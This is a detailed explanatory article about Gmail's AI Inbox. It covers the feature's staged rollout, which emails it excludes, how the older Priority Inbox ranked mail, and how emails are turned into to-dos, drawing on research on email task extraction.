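# Gmail's AI Inbox and its move from suggesting tasks to doing them

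## What AI Inbox is and how it reached users

AI Inbox is a page in Gmail, Google's email service, that shows a to-do list and short summaries instead of a list of messages. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, writes both from the user's incoming mail. (Google's assistant built on these models is also called Gemini.) Google announced AI Inbox on January 8, 2026, and first gave it to a small group of testers. Over the next nine months, Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan, then to those on cheaper plans, then to organizations that pay for Gmail. AI Inbox works only in the United States and only in English, and people who use Gmail for free still do not have it.

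### What is on the screen

Gmail on a computer has a panel on the left with links such as the inbox, sent mail and drafts. AI Inbox is another link in that panel, marked with a small sparkle icon. It opens a page that starts with a greeting that includes a count and shows the time of the last refresh in the corner. 9to5Google's *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox* described this layout on the day of the announcement, and Li's *Gmail rolling out AI Inbox beta for AI Ultra subscribers* described the same layout when the first paying subscribers got AI Inbox.

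A section headed "Suggested to-dos" appears under the greeting. Each item starts with a short description of the task in bold, then gives some detail and links to the email or emails it is based on. Google's demonstration video included to-dos for rescheduling a dentist appointment, replying to a coach and paying a sports tournament fee, as Peters reported in *Google is taking over your Gmail inbox with AI* (2026). Buttons next to an item let the user open the email or reply to it, and a checkmark clears the item once the task is done.

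"Topics to catch up on" sits below the to-dos and holds news that needs no action yet. Gemini groups it under headings such as Events, Travel Planning or Health & Wellness, with bullet points under each. BusinessGhana's *Gmail debuts a personalized AI Inbox* quoted two everyday examples from the launch. One, under "Purchases", covered a clothing return in progress and an order of shirts that had arrived. The other, under "Finances", was about an end-of-year statement from Wealthfront, an investment company.

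The page does not show individual emails, so a user who wants to read one has to follow a link to it or go back to the inbox. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, noted that no emails appeared in the early footage. AI Inbox replaces the traditional list of emails only on its own page, though some early coverage, including the line under the headline of Peters's article, made it sound as if the list was being replaced throughout Gmail. Blake Barnes, the Google vice president in charge of the Gmail product, told reporters that "the traditional inbox will remain available" and that people could switch between the two as they pleased, according to BusinessGhana. Users can also hide AI Inbox altogether with a checkbox in Gmail's settings, according to Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*.

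The two views share the same mail, so an action in one can change the other. If a user clicks "Mark all as read" on a topic, Gmail also marks that topic's emails as read in the ordinary inbox. Someone who uses unread messages as reminders could lose a few of those reminders without having opened the emails.

AI Inbox draws only on mail in Gmail's Primary tab. Gmail can sort marketing into a Promotions tab and notices from social networks into a Social tab, and Primary holds whatever Gmail has not put in another tab. Google warns that a new user's first to-dos and topics can take up to seven days to appear, and that the page may be empty for anyone who has not sent or received email recently.

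On a phone, the link is in the bar at the bottom of the Gmail app. *I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (2026), a review in Android Authority, places it between the buttons for mail and for Google Meet, a video-calling service. The reviewer wrote that the link "broke my muscle memory at first", which led him to try it.

### The problem Google says it is solving

Google argues that people need AI Inbox because they get too much email to deal with as a list. The company wrote in its January 8 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, that email volume was "at an all-time high" and that managing the flow of information had become as important as the emails themselves. It gave no figures for email volume but said Gmail had 3 billion users. It compared AI Inbox to a personal briefing that filters out clutter and puts items such as a bill due tomorrow at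 the top.

Barnes told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*, that users tell Google they are "inundated". Some are also embarrassed, and he recalled one with about 4,000 unread emails saying "don't judge me". He presented AI Inbox as a bet on clearing up this clutter, and acknowledged that the problem was the "furthest out there" in difficulty and execution.

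The evidence Google offered for demand is thin. Munis reported in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle* (2026) that Barnes cited a survey in which 85% of users thought AI in Gmail most helpful when it draws on their own content to tailor its responses. Google surveyed its own customers about personalization in general, not about whether they want a list of tasks where their mail used to be. Peters, who already treats his inbox as a to-do list and thought the idea could be quite useful, worried that a long enough list of tasks would recreate the overload of a full inbox. Barnes had told reporters that Gmail sets no limit on the number of to-dos it might suggest.

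Google has tried to reduce inbox clutter before. Priority Inbox, introduced in 2010, put messages that Gmail predicted to be important above the rest. Category tabs followed in 2013 and are still in use; AI Inbox takes its material from the Primary tab. Inbox by Gmail, a separate app that Google launched in 2014 and shut down in 2019, bundled related messages and pulled out details such as flight times. These features make it the closest predecessor to AI Inbox, and Android Authority's *Gmail will soon help you make sense of your messy inbox, Inbox-style* (2026) compared the two on the day AI Inbox launched.

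Those designs mostly rearranged messages. If an email was sorted wrongly, its owner could still find it and read what the sender wrote. In AI Inbox, Gemini also writes the text that users read first, so it can misstate a message's content as well as misjudge its importance. AI Inbox links to the source emails partly for this reason, but the links help only users who click them.

### From testers to paying customers

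Whether someone could use AI Inbox on a given date depended on their type of Gmail account and what they paid. Anyone can open a personal account for free. A Workspace account belongs to an employer, school or other organization, which runs it for its members and usually pays for one of several editions, such as Business Standard or Enterprise Plus. Google also sells individuals three AI plans that add features to a personal account: AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. In January, Pro cost $19.99 a month in the United States and Ultra cost $249.99.

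In the January release, Google gave AI Inbox only to "trusted testers" whom it had selected, and they could use it only in the United States, in a web browser and with a personal account. Testers could not yet mark a to-do as finished, but Barnes said Google was working on a way to do so. On the same day, Google announced AI Overviews (which summarize long threads and answer questions about a user's mail), Suggested Replies, the drafting tool Help Me Write, and Proofread, which checks grammar and style.

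Ultra subscribers did not get AI Inbox in January, though some later accounts of the launch say they did. The mistake is easy to make because Proofread and the question-answering part of AI Overviews went to Pro and Ultra subscribers the day AI Inbox was announced. Axios' *Google is adding an "AI Inbox" to Gmail* (2026) described Proofread as a feature for paid subscribers and AI Inbox as limited to a small group of testers.

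Google then began releasing AI Inbox to Ultra subscribers on March 31 as a beta, or test version. Ubergizmo (2026) confirmed that subscribers outside the United States were not included. The plan cost $249.99 a month, or about $3,000 a year, which was more than twelve times the price of Pro, though it covered much else besides AI Inbox. Few people probably bought it just for AI Inbox, so early impressions came from testers Google had picked and from customers unusually keen on AI. The phone version arrived during this period. Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, in a copy from May, still lists Ultra as the only plan with AI Inbox, but shows it as available on iPhone and Android as well as the web.

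On May 19, at Google's annual developer conference, the company announced a wider release of AI Inbox. *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026) said it was starting to reach all AI Plus and AI Pro subscribers in the United States. Google also added draft replies, links to relevant files, and controls for dismissing a suggestion and marking a whole topic as read. Kim also listed marking a task as done as a new feature, although Li had already seen a checkmark beside each to-do in the Ultra beta. Google had also moved the AI Inbox link in the side panel. It was above the ordinary inbox in January, but Li (2026), in *'Gmail Live' is a new way to search emails*, found it just below.

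Organizations waited longest for AI Inbox. In January, Barnes told reporters that many of the new features would come to Workspace soon, "some as early as next month", Axios reported. Proofread arrived in February. AI Inbox was available by May as a preview for Enterprise Plus customers, and it went to paid Workspace accounts more widely in October. Releasebot, a site that republishes companies' product announcements, has the text of Google's October 15 post in *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Organizations can choose to receive new Google features early or on a later schedule. The early group began to receive AI Inbox on October 12 and the later group on October 26. Google allowed up to 15 days for each group, so the last eligible accounts should have had it by about November 10.

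Google's post is inconsistent about which editions qualify. It lists Business Starter, Enterprise Starter and AI Pro for Education as eligible, along with the Standard and Plus editions and Frontline Plus, but a note further down postpones the Starter and Education editions to "the coming months". *Gmail の「AI Inbox」機能、米国・英語の Google Workspace ユーザーも利用可能に* (2026), from the Japanese technology site HelenTech, draws on the same post and repeats both statements without resolving the conflict. Google most likely plans to bring AI Inbox to all the listed editions, with Starter and Education customers still waiting, but the note could also be left over from an earlier version of the post.

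### Who has it now

As of early December 2026, AI Inbox is open to personal account holders who subscribe to AI Plus, AI Pro or AI Ultra, and to members of organizations with paid Workspace editions, subject to the doubt just described about Starter and Education. Both groups must be in the United States, have Gmail set to English, and have turned on smart features, the settings that let Google use their content for tools like this one. In *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, Mehta (2026) confirmed in October that personal accounts still needed a paid plan after the Workspace release.

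On November 10, Google (2026) announced a broader rollout of two Gemini tools in Gmail, the summaries at the top of long email threads and a version of Help Me Write without personalization. The rollout covered all Workspace customers and personal accounts whose users are 18 or older and have smart features on, but it did not include AI Inbox. The only later Gmail entry in Releasebot's log, from November 19, concerns emailing the guests of a calendar event.

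Google said in January that it would bring its new Gmail features to more languages and regions in the coming months. In September it opened the question-answering part of AI Overviews to paying users in most of the world, provided they use Gmail in English. It has given no date for AI Inbox outside the United States.

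## Which messages it considers and how it ranks them

AI Inbox narrows the user's mail down to the messages that matter before Gemini writes any to-dos. Google publishes the rules for which messages AI Inbox leaves out, but has said much less about how it ranks the rest, beyond naming a few signals. Google engineers did publish the full method behind Priority Inbox, Gmail's 2010 ranking feature. Google has not said that AI Inbox uses this method, but the method shows in detail how Gmail has learned what matters to each person.

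### What the filter leaves out

AI Inbox considers only the Primary tab and skips spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. Archiving takes a message out of the inbox but keeps it in the account. Muting stops new replies from bringing a conversation back to the inbox, and snoozing hides a message until a time the user picks. According to Google's help page, AI Inbox also "does not support attachments, delegated inboxes, or encrypted emails".

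The Primary rule makes AI Inbox depend on how well Gmail sorts mail into tabs. If Gmail puts a school's email about a field trip in Promotions, AI Inbox will not show it, even if the deadline is close. The Updates tab collects transactions and confirmations, according to *How Gmail's tabbed inbox works and what it means for your emails*, a guide from the marketing-software company Birdeye. Yet Google gives purchase confirmations and restaurant reservations as examples of what AI Inbox puts under topics. Some of this mail may land in Primary anyway, or Google may apply the rule less strictly than its wording suggests. For people who use the Updates tab, AI Inbox may miss a bill that lands there.

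Spam Resource (2026), a site about email delivery, cited a 2024 survey in which only about half of email users had a tabbed inbox turned on. Google has not explained what "Primary" means for the rest. If it means all their inbox mail, AI Inbox has to process marketing that tabs would have filtered out. Google's *Add or remove inbox categories in Gmail* also describes an option to show starred messages in Primary. Starring a misfiled email might therefore lead AI Inbox to consider it, though Google does not say so.

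Attachments matter because many bills arrive as PDFs. If a plumber writes "Invoice attached, thanks!" and the amount and due date appear only in the PDF, AI Inbox might suggest looking at the invoice, but it can't use the due date to rank the item near the top, even if payment is due tomorrow. Since May, AI Inbox has shown a link beside any to-do that requires reviewing a Google Doc, Sheet or Slide, according to Kim, who did not say whether Gemini reads the file. A contract sent as a PDF could come without such a link.

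Delegation lets one person read and send mail from another's account, as an executive's assistant might. An account can have up to 1,000 delegates, and 40 can use it at once, according to a Google (2026) post about bringing delegation to the Gmail phone app. The exclusion most likely means that an assistant who opens the executive's mail will not see AI Inbox there. The executive may still have it, but in many offices the assistant does the tasks.

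Encryption matters most to organizations such as hospitals and law firms. When Google refers to encrypted messages, it presumably means those with extra encryption that keeps its own servers from reading them, since its systems can read ordinary Gmail messages. Gemini therefore cannot turn a court deadline in one of these messages into a to-do.

Some of these rules seem to have changed since January, when Peters (2026) tested AI Inbox and found two conversations he had already archived, as he described in *Google's AI Inbox could be a glimpse of Gmail's future*. This is odd because Google had told Android Authority that it treated archiving an email as a sign that the user had already looked at the task. Google's *Organize your emails into categories* also says that archived mail does not appear in any category, so a strict Primary-only rule should have kept both conversations out. Google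 may have added the rule later, or the test version may have applied it loosely. By October, when the Workspace release began, HelenTech reported that Google's help page listed archived mail among the exclusions.

The exclusion suits Peters, who archives an email once he has decided what to do about it. It works less well for people who archive first and act later. Even in his case, the tax conversation contained a real task. He and his wife still had to send their accountant a letter, though he didn't need a reminder that day.

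Android Authority reported in January that AI Inbox would remind users of emails they had snoozed or forgotten to answer, but according to Google's current help page, it filters out snoozed mail. Both could be true, since Gmail returns a snoozed email to the inbox at the chosen time and AI Inbox could pick it up then. Even so, if a bill is due on Sunday and the user snoozes it until Monday, they would get no warning in either AI Inbox or the regular inbox.

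Google does not say how far back AI Inbox looks, but its warning that the page may be empty for people without recent email suggests some limit. AI Inbox could miss a two-month-old email about a policy that expires this week.

### The signals Google has named

Google says AI Inbox identifies a user's "VIPs", the people whose mail matters most to them. In its January announcement, Google named three signals: people the user emails frequently, people in their contacts, and relationships AI Inbox can infer from message content. For instance, an email that opens with "Hi Mom" suggests that the sender is the user's child, even if the two rarely email. Peters reported that AI Inbox also uses what the user responds to quickest.

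Each of these signals can mislead. Counting emails favors coworkers over relatives who prefer to call, and a contacts list can be full of people the user has not spoken to in years. Reply speed may be the least reliable, because people often answer easy messages first. A user might accept a lunch invitation within seconds but leave a question from the tax office for a week because it is hard to answer.

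The VIP signals also do not explain Google's example of a bill due tomorrow, since few people exchange emails with their electric company. To put the bill first, AI Inbox must also consider what the message says and when the payment is due. Android Authority's list of things AI Inbox would emphasize also suggests that content matters: bills, doctor's appointments, deliveries and changes to events. Google has not said which counts more when the VIP signals and the content conflict, such as when a spouse sends a joke and a stranger sends an urgent request.

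Google has not published how much weight each signal gets, whether AI Inbox combines them into a single score, or where it draws the line between messages it shows and messages it leaves out. The cutoff is apparently not a fixed count, since there is no limit on the number of to-dos. Kim's post in May added nothing about ranking, and neither did Google's October announcement for organizations, which Releasebot republished.

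It is also unclear how much of the ranking Gemini does. 9to5Google reported that Gemini 3 powers AI Inbox, while Google wrote more loosely that Gemini 3 made "many" of its new Gmail features possible. Older classifiers (programs trained to sort things into categories) do at least part of the selection, since AI Inbox uses Gmail's long-standing sorting of mail into tabs.

Gmail also still predicts which emails are important and puts a yellow marker next to them. According to Google's *Importance markers in Gmail*, it bases these predictions on:

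- whom the user emails, and how often
- which emails they open, reply to, star, archive or delete
- keywords in the emails they usually read

Other Gmail features use similar information. Search results consider a user's frequent contacts and most-clicked emails, according to Google's *Gmail's upgraded search results help you find the emails you want, faster*. A sorting option for the Promotions tab favors the brands a user engages with most, according to Google's *Introducing a new purchase tracking view and more relevant promotions in Gmail*. Google could plausibly reuse these predictions in AI Inbox and have Gemini read only the messages that look promising, which would save a lot of computing, but it has not said whether it does. Users can tell Gmail to stop using their past actions for importance markers, but Google does not say whether that setting affects AI Inbox.

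### How Priority Inbox ranked mail

Google launched Priority Inbox on August 30, 2010. Aberdeen (2010) wrote in *Email overload?* that Google's own staff received hundreds and sometimes thousands of messages a day, and that it took too long to work out which ones needed reading or a reply. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, gives the technical account. The three engineers presented the paper at a machine-learning workshop that year, according to Aberdeen's Google staff profile (*Douglas Aberdeen*).

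The engineers wanted Priority Inbox to work without asking users to label their mail, so they defined importance by how users acted on it. An email counted as important if the user acted on it within a set period, for example by opening it, replying to it or correcting its importance marker. The period began less than 24 hours after delivery and lasted some number of days. Gmail didn't use an email for training if the user had no chance to see it. Priority Inbox then estimated how likely the user was to act on each new email in this way.

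It based the estimate on many hundreds of features, or measurable facts about a message. Aberdeen and colleagues put them in four groups:

- Social features described the user's history with the sender, such as the share of the sender's mail that the user reads.
- Content features covered headers and recent words that tend to go with the user acting on an email or ignoring it.
- Thread features recorded what the user had done in the conversation so far, such as starting it.
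- Label features covered the labels that the user's own filters apply to mail.

Gmail turned each measurement into yes-or-no features. "Reads more than 80% of this sender's mail" could be one, for example, with a value of 1 if true and 0 if false. Each feature had two weights. The global weight, g, reflected how Gmail users in general behaved, and the personal weight, w, reflected how this user differed from them. Adding up the weights of the features that were present gave the email a score, s:

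s = (f₁g₁ + … + fₙgₙ) + (f₁w₁ + … + fₙ₊ₖwₙ₊ₖ)

Here f is the value of a feature, n is the number of features in the global model, and k is the number of extra features that exist only in the personal model. A standard formula, the logistic function, then turned the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the user will act on the email, and higher scores mean a higher chance. The split into global and personal weights let Gmail make reasonable predictions for a new user from other users' behavior, then adjust them based on what the new user did.

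Gmail adjusted the weights by comparing p, its predicted probability that the user would act on an email, with what the user did. The error was 1 − p if the user acted on the email and −p if they ignored it. Gmail disregarded errors smaller than a set tolerance. For larger errors, it raised the weights of the features that were present if the user had acted and lowered them if not. A manual correction changed the weights more than an ordinary open or reply did, and a new user's personal weights changed faster than an established user's.

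Finally, Gmail set a cutoff score for each user and marked emails that scored above it as important. Aberdeen and colleagues found that people varied hugely in how much mail they wanted marked, and that Gmail couldn't infer this from their actions, partly because many people open mail that is interesting but not important. Gmail therefore let users tune the cutoff. When someone repeatedly corrected Gmail in the same direction, it moved their cutoff right away.

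### An example with three emails

The numbers here are invented, and a real model would use hundreds of features. Suppose a user receives three emails. A colleague has replied in a thread that the user started, a school parents' mailing list has sent a message, and a clinic that has never written before asks the user to confirm a scan. The global weights are:

- −1.0 for every email, as a starting point
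- +1.5 if the user reads most of the sender's mail
- +1.0 if the user started the thread
- −1.2 if the email comes from a mailing list
- +0.8 if the subject line contains "confirm"

The user reads most of what the colleague and the mailing list send, so the colleague's reply scores −1.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 and the list message scores −1.0 + 1.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. The clinic has no history with the user, so its email scores −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. With a cutoff of 0, Gmail marks only the colleague's reply as important.

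Suppose Gmail has also learned this user's habits. The user helps run the parents' group and often answers its list, so the personal weight for mailing lists is +1.6. They start many threads and rarely go back to them, so the weight for threads they started is −0.9. They also ignore most emails with "confirm" in the subject, because these usually come from shops, so the weight for that word is −0.5.

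| Email | Global score | Chance of action | Personal adjustment | Final score | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' mailing list | −0.7 | 33% | +1.6 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Colleague's reply | 1.5 | 82% | −0.9 | 0.6 | 65% |
| Clinic's request | −0.2 | 45% | −0.5 | −0.7 | 33% |

The list message moves from last place to first, and the clinic's request drops from second to last. Gmail now marks the list message and the colleague's reply as important. If the user keeps marking such emails as unimportant, Gmail might raise the user's cutoff to 0.7 and would then mark only the list message as important.

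The clinic's email may be the one that matters most, but nothing in this user's past behavior points to that.

### How well the old method worked

Priority Inbox was right about 80% of the time, give or take 5 percentage points, by its own definition of importance. It missed important mail three to four times as often as it marked unimportant mail as important. If both rates are shares of all mail, then out of every 100 emails it missed about 15 or 16 that the user went on to act on and wrongly marked 4 or 5 as important. Aberdeen and colleagues argued that many of the misses were correct decisions, since people read plenty of mail they would admit is unimportant.

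In another test, on 160,000 emails that users had marked by hand, the global model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal models cut that to 38%, and adding personal cutoffs cut it to 31%. The error rates are high partly because people mostly mark an email when Gmail has got it wrong, so the sample is full of hard cases. The improvement is therefore more informative than the rates, and half of it came from the cutoffs, which users tuned by hand.

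Google also reported that, among its own employees, about 2,000 Priority Inbox users spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported a larger difference among Gmail users in general, with Priority Inbox users spending 15% less time reading email than people without it. Neither account describes random assignment, so part of the difference could come from who chose to turn the feature on. The time savings also do not show whether people missed anything important.

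When Priority Inbox failed to identify an important message, the message still appeared further down the list. A user who relies only on AI Inbox's page may never see a message it leaves out.

### What reading the message adds

Priority Inbox could learn that a user tends to act on emails containing "deadline", but it had no good way to tell "the deadline is Friday" from "there is no deadline". A language model such as Gemini can usually tell these apart, and it can also work out which date "by the end of next week" refers to.

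In June, Android Authority's reviewer described an email that AI Inbox listed as a topic and that he thought he might otherwise have missed. It came from his apartment complex's online forum, which sends him dozens of near-identical emails a month. The subject line was "A new post has been added to the wall", but the message warned about unauthorized parking. A method that relied on the sender and subject line would probably have ranked it low, along with the forum's other posts.

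The same reviewer noticed that when he and his partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes showed it to only one of them. Personal ranking could explain this, since two people can have different histories with the same sender. Gemini could also have scored the same text differently on two occasions. Users cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how AI Inbox scores messages.

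Gemini cannot tell from a message what the user has already arranged. Peters found that AI Inbox guessed wrongly about what was relevant to him that day. He and his wife already had a plan for the tax letter, and they were discussing potty training in person. He keeps only unresolved emails in his inbox, so the six there were the best guide to what he still had to deal with, but AI Inbox did not seem to take that into account.

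### What past behavior gets wrong

Learning from behavior also tends to reinforce itself. People are more likely to open an email Gmail has marked as important, and Gmail counts the opening as evidence that the label was correct. Aberdeen and colleagues measured a small version of this effect, with accuracy 2 or 3% higher for active Priority Inbox users. The effect could be stronger if AI Inbox learns from clicks on its own page, because users cannot click on a message the page does not show.

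Priority Inbox ignored actions taken after its time limit, so a reply sent weeks later didn't count as evidence that a difficult email was important. If AI Inbox favors the emails people answer fastest, it could also rank important emails too low when they take longer to answer.

First-time senders are the hardest to rank for any method based on past correspondence. A lawyer handling a relative's estate, or the clinic in the example, is not in the user's contacts and has never had a reply from them. Gemini can make up for this by reading the message, since "confirm by Thursday or we will release your appointment" is important whoever sends it. Whether the email reaches the top of the page depends on how much weight AI Inbox gives to the text compared with whether the sender is one of the user's VIPs.

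Users have little control over that balance. They can remove a to-do or rate it, but Google does not say whether a rating changes what AI Inbox shows them later. Android Authority's reviewer wanted to choose which emails it always or never shows. Barnes told Peters in January that people might eventually be able to tell AI Inbox to watch for emails from a certain person, but Google's help page lists no such control. That control would help with the clinic only if the user already knew that the clinic was going to write.

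## How an email becomes a to-do or a topic

Google has described what AI Inbox produces, but not how Gemini turns an email into a to-do or topic. Still, any system that turns mail into a task list has to make much the same decisions. Google confirms some of these for AI Inbox in its documents, and others follow from what reviewers saw on the page.

### The steps

1. The system finds a request, promise or deadline in the mail. Google confirms this step. According to HelenTech's account of its October post, AI Inbox extracts action items, deliverables and deadlines from email exchanges.
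2. It decides whether the task falls to this user. An email to ten people may ask only one of them to do something. Google's help page describes to-dos as items "that need your attention", which implies this step, but Google doesn't explain how it works.
3. It works out the date. "By Friday" is useless without knowing when the sender wrote it. Google's example of a bill due tomorrow suggests that AI Inbox can handle dates like this, but it has not explained how.
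4. It merges duplicates. An invoice and two reminders should produce one to-do. Android Authority's reviewer found that AI Inbox lists every thread behind a task when there is more than one, so it does combine threads at least some of the time.
5. It writes the item. Google's help page confirms the bold text stating what to do, and the reviewer saw a longer AI-written description with it.
6. It attaches the source. The link beside an item can open an email, a chat or "another source", according to the help page.
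7. It removes the item once the user has done the task. Users can do this themselves with a "Mark done" button.

Gemini may handle the first five steps together, since a language model can go straight from reading a thread to writing a to-do. It still helps to consider them separately, because a to-do with the wrong date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

Google's help page also says that to-dos come from "incoming emails", so AI Inbox may not list a promise the user makes in a sent email, such as "I'll send you the photos tonight", unless the other person replies. Sent mail may still have some effect, since Google's warning about empty pages mentions both sent and received email.

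### A tournament fee in three messages

An invented version of the tournament fee example from Google's demonstration makes a good test. Alex, who uses AI Inbox, has a daughter, Maya, with Sam. On Monday, November 2, Maya's coach emails both parents to say that the tournament fee is $60 and that they should pay "by next Friday". On Wednesday the coach writes in the same thread that the fee has gone up to $75 and is still due on the 13th. On Thursday Sam replies to everyone, "I paid the $60 on Monday. Can you get the rest?"

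Alex's to-do should be to pay the remaining $15 by Friday, November 13. Gemini could get this wrong at every step.

| Step | Correct result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the task | A payment is still due | Gemini takes "I paid" to mean that the matter is closed and lists nothing |
| Decide whose it is | Alex owes the rest | Gemini takes "you" to mean the coach, who also received Sam's reply |
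| Work out the date | Friday, November 13 | Gemini takes "next Friday" to mean November 6 |
| Merge duplicates | One to-do | Alex gets one to-do for $60 and another for $75 |
| Write the item | Pay the remaining $15 | Gemini writes $75, and Alex overpays |
| Attach the source | A link to the whole thread | The link opens only the coach's first email |
| Remove the item | It disappears once Alex has paid | It stays after Alex pays the coach in cash |

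The date in the first email is ambiguous because some people take "next Friday", written on a Monday, to mean that week and others the week after, but the second email settles it. Gemini also has to count from the day the coach wrote, not the day it processes the email. If it processed the first email alone on November 9 and counted from then, it could arrive at November 20.

The amount is harder because $15 does not appear in the thread. Gemini has to treat the second price as replacing the first, then subtract what Sam has paid.

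If Sam had written "I'll take care of it" instead, the fee should appear on Sam's to-do list, not Alex's. This could be another reason Android Authority's reviewer and his partner did not always see the same items.

### Research on extracting tasks

Before today's language models existed, Microsoft researchers built what they believed was the first system to write to-do items from emails (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020, *Smart To-Do*). It looked for promises the sender had made, such as "I'll keep you posted", whereas many of the items AI Inbox lists are requests from other people. They used Avocado, a research collection of about 938,000 emails from the mailboxes of 279 employees.

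A classifier trained on about 9,000 examples that three people had labeled first scored how likely each sentence was to be a promise. It found 84% of the promises, and 86% of the sentences it flagged were promises.

A promise often makes little sense alone, so the system then looked for helpful sentences in the same email and the one before it. It gave each sentence s a relevance score:

relevance(s) = h(s) · h(E)

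E is the promise together with the subject line and the ten most frequent words in the messages. The function h turns text into a list of numbers, and the dot product of two lists tends to be high when the texts are about similar things. In 100 emails that the researchers checked by hand, the best version of h ranked at least one helpful sentence in the top two 85% of the time. Forty-four of the emails were replies, and in 31 of those the earlier email contained a helpful sentence.

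Finally, a neural network wrote the to-do. It either chose each word from its vocabulary or copied it from the email, which helped with names and dates. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the results with to-dos written by people, using two measures of shared wording that run from 0 to 1. BLEU counts matching runs of words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. The system scored 0.23 on BLEU and 0.63 on ROUGE-L. To-dos written by two people for the same email scored 0.21 and 0.60 when compared with each other.

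The system therefore matched people's wording about as well as people matched each other's, but these measures are a poor test of whether a to-do is right. For one email, a person wrote "Take a look at Bug 62 and get back to Raymond." The system wrote "Take a look at periodic and get back to Raymond", which shares most of the words but omits the bug that Raymond's colleague needed to look at. In the tournament example, "pay $75" and "pay $15" differ by a single word.

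Current language models rarely write sentences that clumsy, but recent research suggests that deciding what counts as a task is harder. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) tested eleven systems on 231 Italian and English emails from the researcher's own inbox, 20 of which called for action within 48 hours. One system was a version of Gemma 4, a smaller Google model related to Gemini that anyone can download. It created 24 tasks, of which only 5 were right, and missed the other 15 emails that called for action.

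A much simpler program, which used the same kind of formula as Priority Inbox and learned from Lucca's own labels, also found 5 of the 20 and created only 2 useless tasks. But it wrongly ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task, while Gemma ignored 3. Gemma's mistakes were mostly clutter, which a user can dismiss, while the simpler program's mistakes were harder to notice and probably more harmful.

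Lucca also tested whether a model could identify the sender's relationship to the inbox's owner, such as client, supplier or relative. Using the text of one message, Gemma was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common answer. Reusing Lucca's earlier label for the same address was right 98.6% of the time, but this was possible for only 63% of the emails. An email that opens "Can you send it over?" could be from a paying client or a stranger, so AI Inbox's VIP signals should give it an advantage at this task.

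Gemma found 13 tasks, up from 5, with the help of the sender's relationship to the recipient and a rule for automated alerts from monitoring services. Much of that gain may come from the rule. In the first six days after Lucca added the rule to the working system, it produced 22 of the 23 tasks the system identified. An ordinary family inbox has few such alerts.

People find these decisions hard too. Two other people labeled 60 of the emails without seeing Lucca's answers. They largely agreed with Lucca on each email's type, scoring 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether an email needed a reply, they scored 0.15 and 0.05. Someone who doesn't know the owner can recognize a request but often can't tell whether the owner needs to answer it. This is one person's inbox and the models are small, so the scores are weak evidence of how often AI Inbox is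 wrong. The disagreement between people is more relevant, because a stronger model would still have to learn what each user considers a task.

*WildClawBench* (2026) tests the later steps by having an AI system pull a user's tasks from workplace chat messages. The system gets credit for using an expense report's revised deadline instead of the old one, and for working out deadlines that nobody stated outright. It must not create tasks from newsletters or vendor spam. Using the old $60 fee in Alex's to-do would be the same kind of mistake as using the old deadline.

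*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a test of AI assistants' memory, describes a failure that would be easy to miss. The assistant found three relevant emails but opened only two. Its plan dealt correctly with a privacy problem and an unreliable export tool, but it left out who should do the work and when, which was in the unopened email. If Gemini skipped Sam's reply in the same way, Alex would get a clear to-do to pay $75.

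Software may not report an error when this happens. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 206 email and office tasks in a simulated mailbox. The best model passed 33.5% of them, even though 99.7% of its individual operations, such as searching or opening a message, ran without an error. It passed 38% of tasks that involved one kind of data, such as messages, but 17% of those that combined three, such as messages, calendar and contacts. The pass rates come from a single run of each model and are probably out of date, since today's leading models are newer. Mehta reports that AI Inbox can now draw on other Google apps such as Calendar, so combining sources matters more for it than it did in January.

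### How topics differ

A topic draws on several updates about the same thing, often from separate threads. According to HelenTech, Google's October post describes topics as summaries of important decisions and changes in status. To write one, Gemini has to group the related emails, identify what has changed and put the result under a suitable heading.

Suppose a user is planning a trip and gets emails from an airline confirming the flight, a hotel changing the check-in time, and a friend suggesting a restaurant. AI Inbox might group all three under "Travel Planning", even though their senders and subject lines differ. If the user has two trips coming up, it could attach the hotel's change to the wrong one. It could also repeat the old check-in time from the original booking.

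Simple updates take less work to produce. Android Authority's reviewer got a topic confirming that his Best Buy order had been picked up, and Gmail could have produced it from a single email.

The line between topics and to-dos is not always clear. Google gives the due date of a utility or credit-card bill as an example of a to-do, but the reviewer mentioned bills that were almost due while describing the topics section. A flight confirmation that asks the passenger to check in by a certain time can also belong in both sections. If Gemini lists it only as a topic, someone who reads just the to-dos won't see the deadline.

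Google's help page lists no "Mark done" or "Remove" option for topics. Users can rate a topic or mark its emails as read, but marking as read has no effect on emails they have already opened.

### How AI Inbox judges that a task is done

In January, Google told Android Authority that it used signals such as reading, archiving or deleting an email to tell whether a user had already looked at a suggested task. But a user might look at a task without finishing it, for example by opening an email to find a phone number, getting interrupted and forgetting to call. If AI Inbox drops the to-do at that point, the user loses a reminder they still need.

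A phone call causes the opposite problem. One launch example in TechBriefly's *Google introduces AI Inbox to organize Gmail tasks and updates* (2026) was a to-do for calling a dermatologist to confirm a mailing address for a prescription refill. If the user calls and the clinic corrects the address, the user's mailbox looks the same as if the user had forgotten to call. Peters pointed out in January that Gmail would not detect a call like this. Gemini could infer that the task was finished if the clinic later emailed a confirmation, but Google has not said whether it does this.

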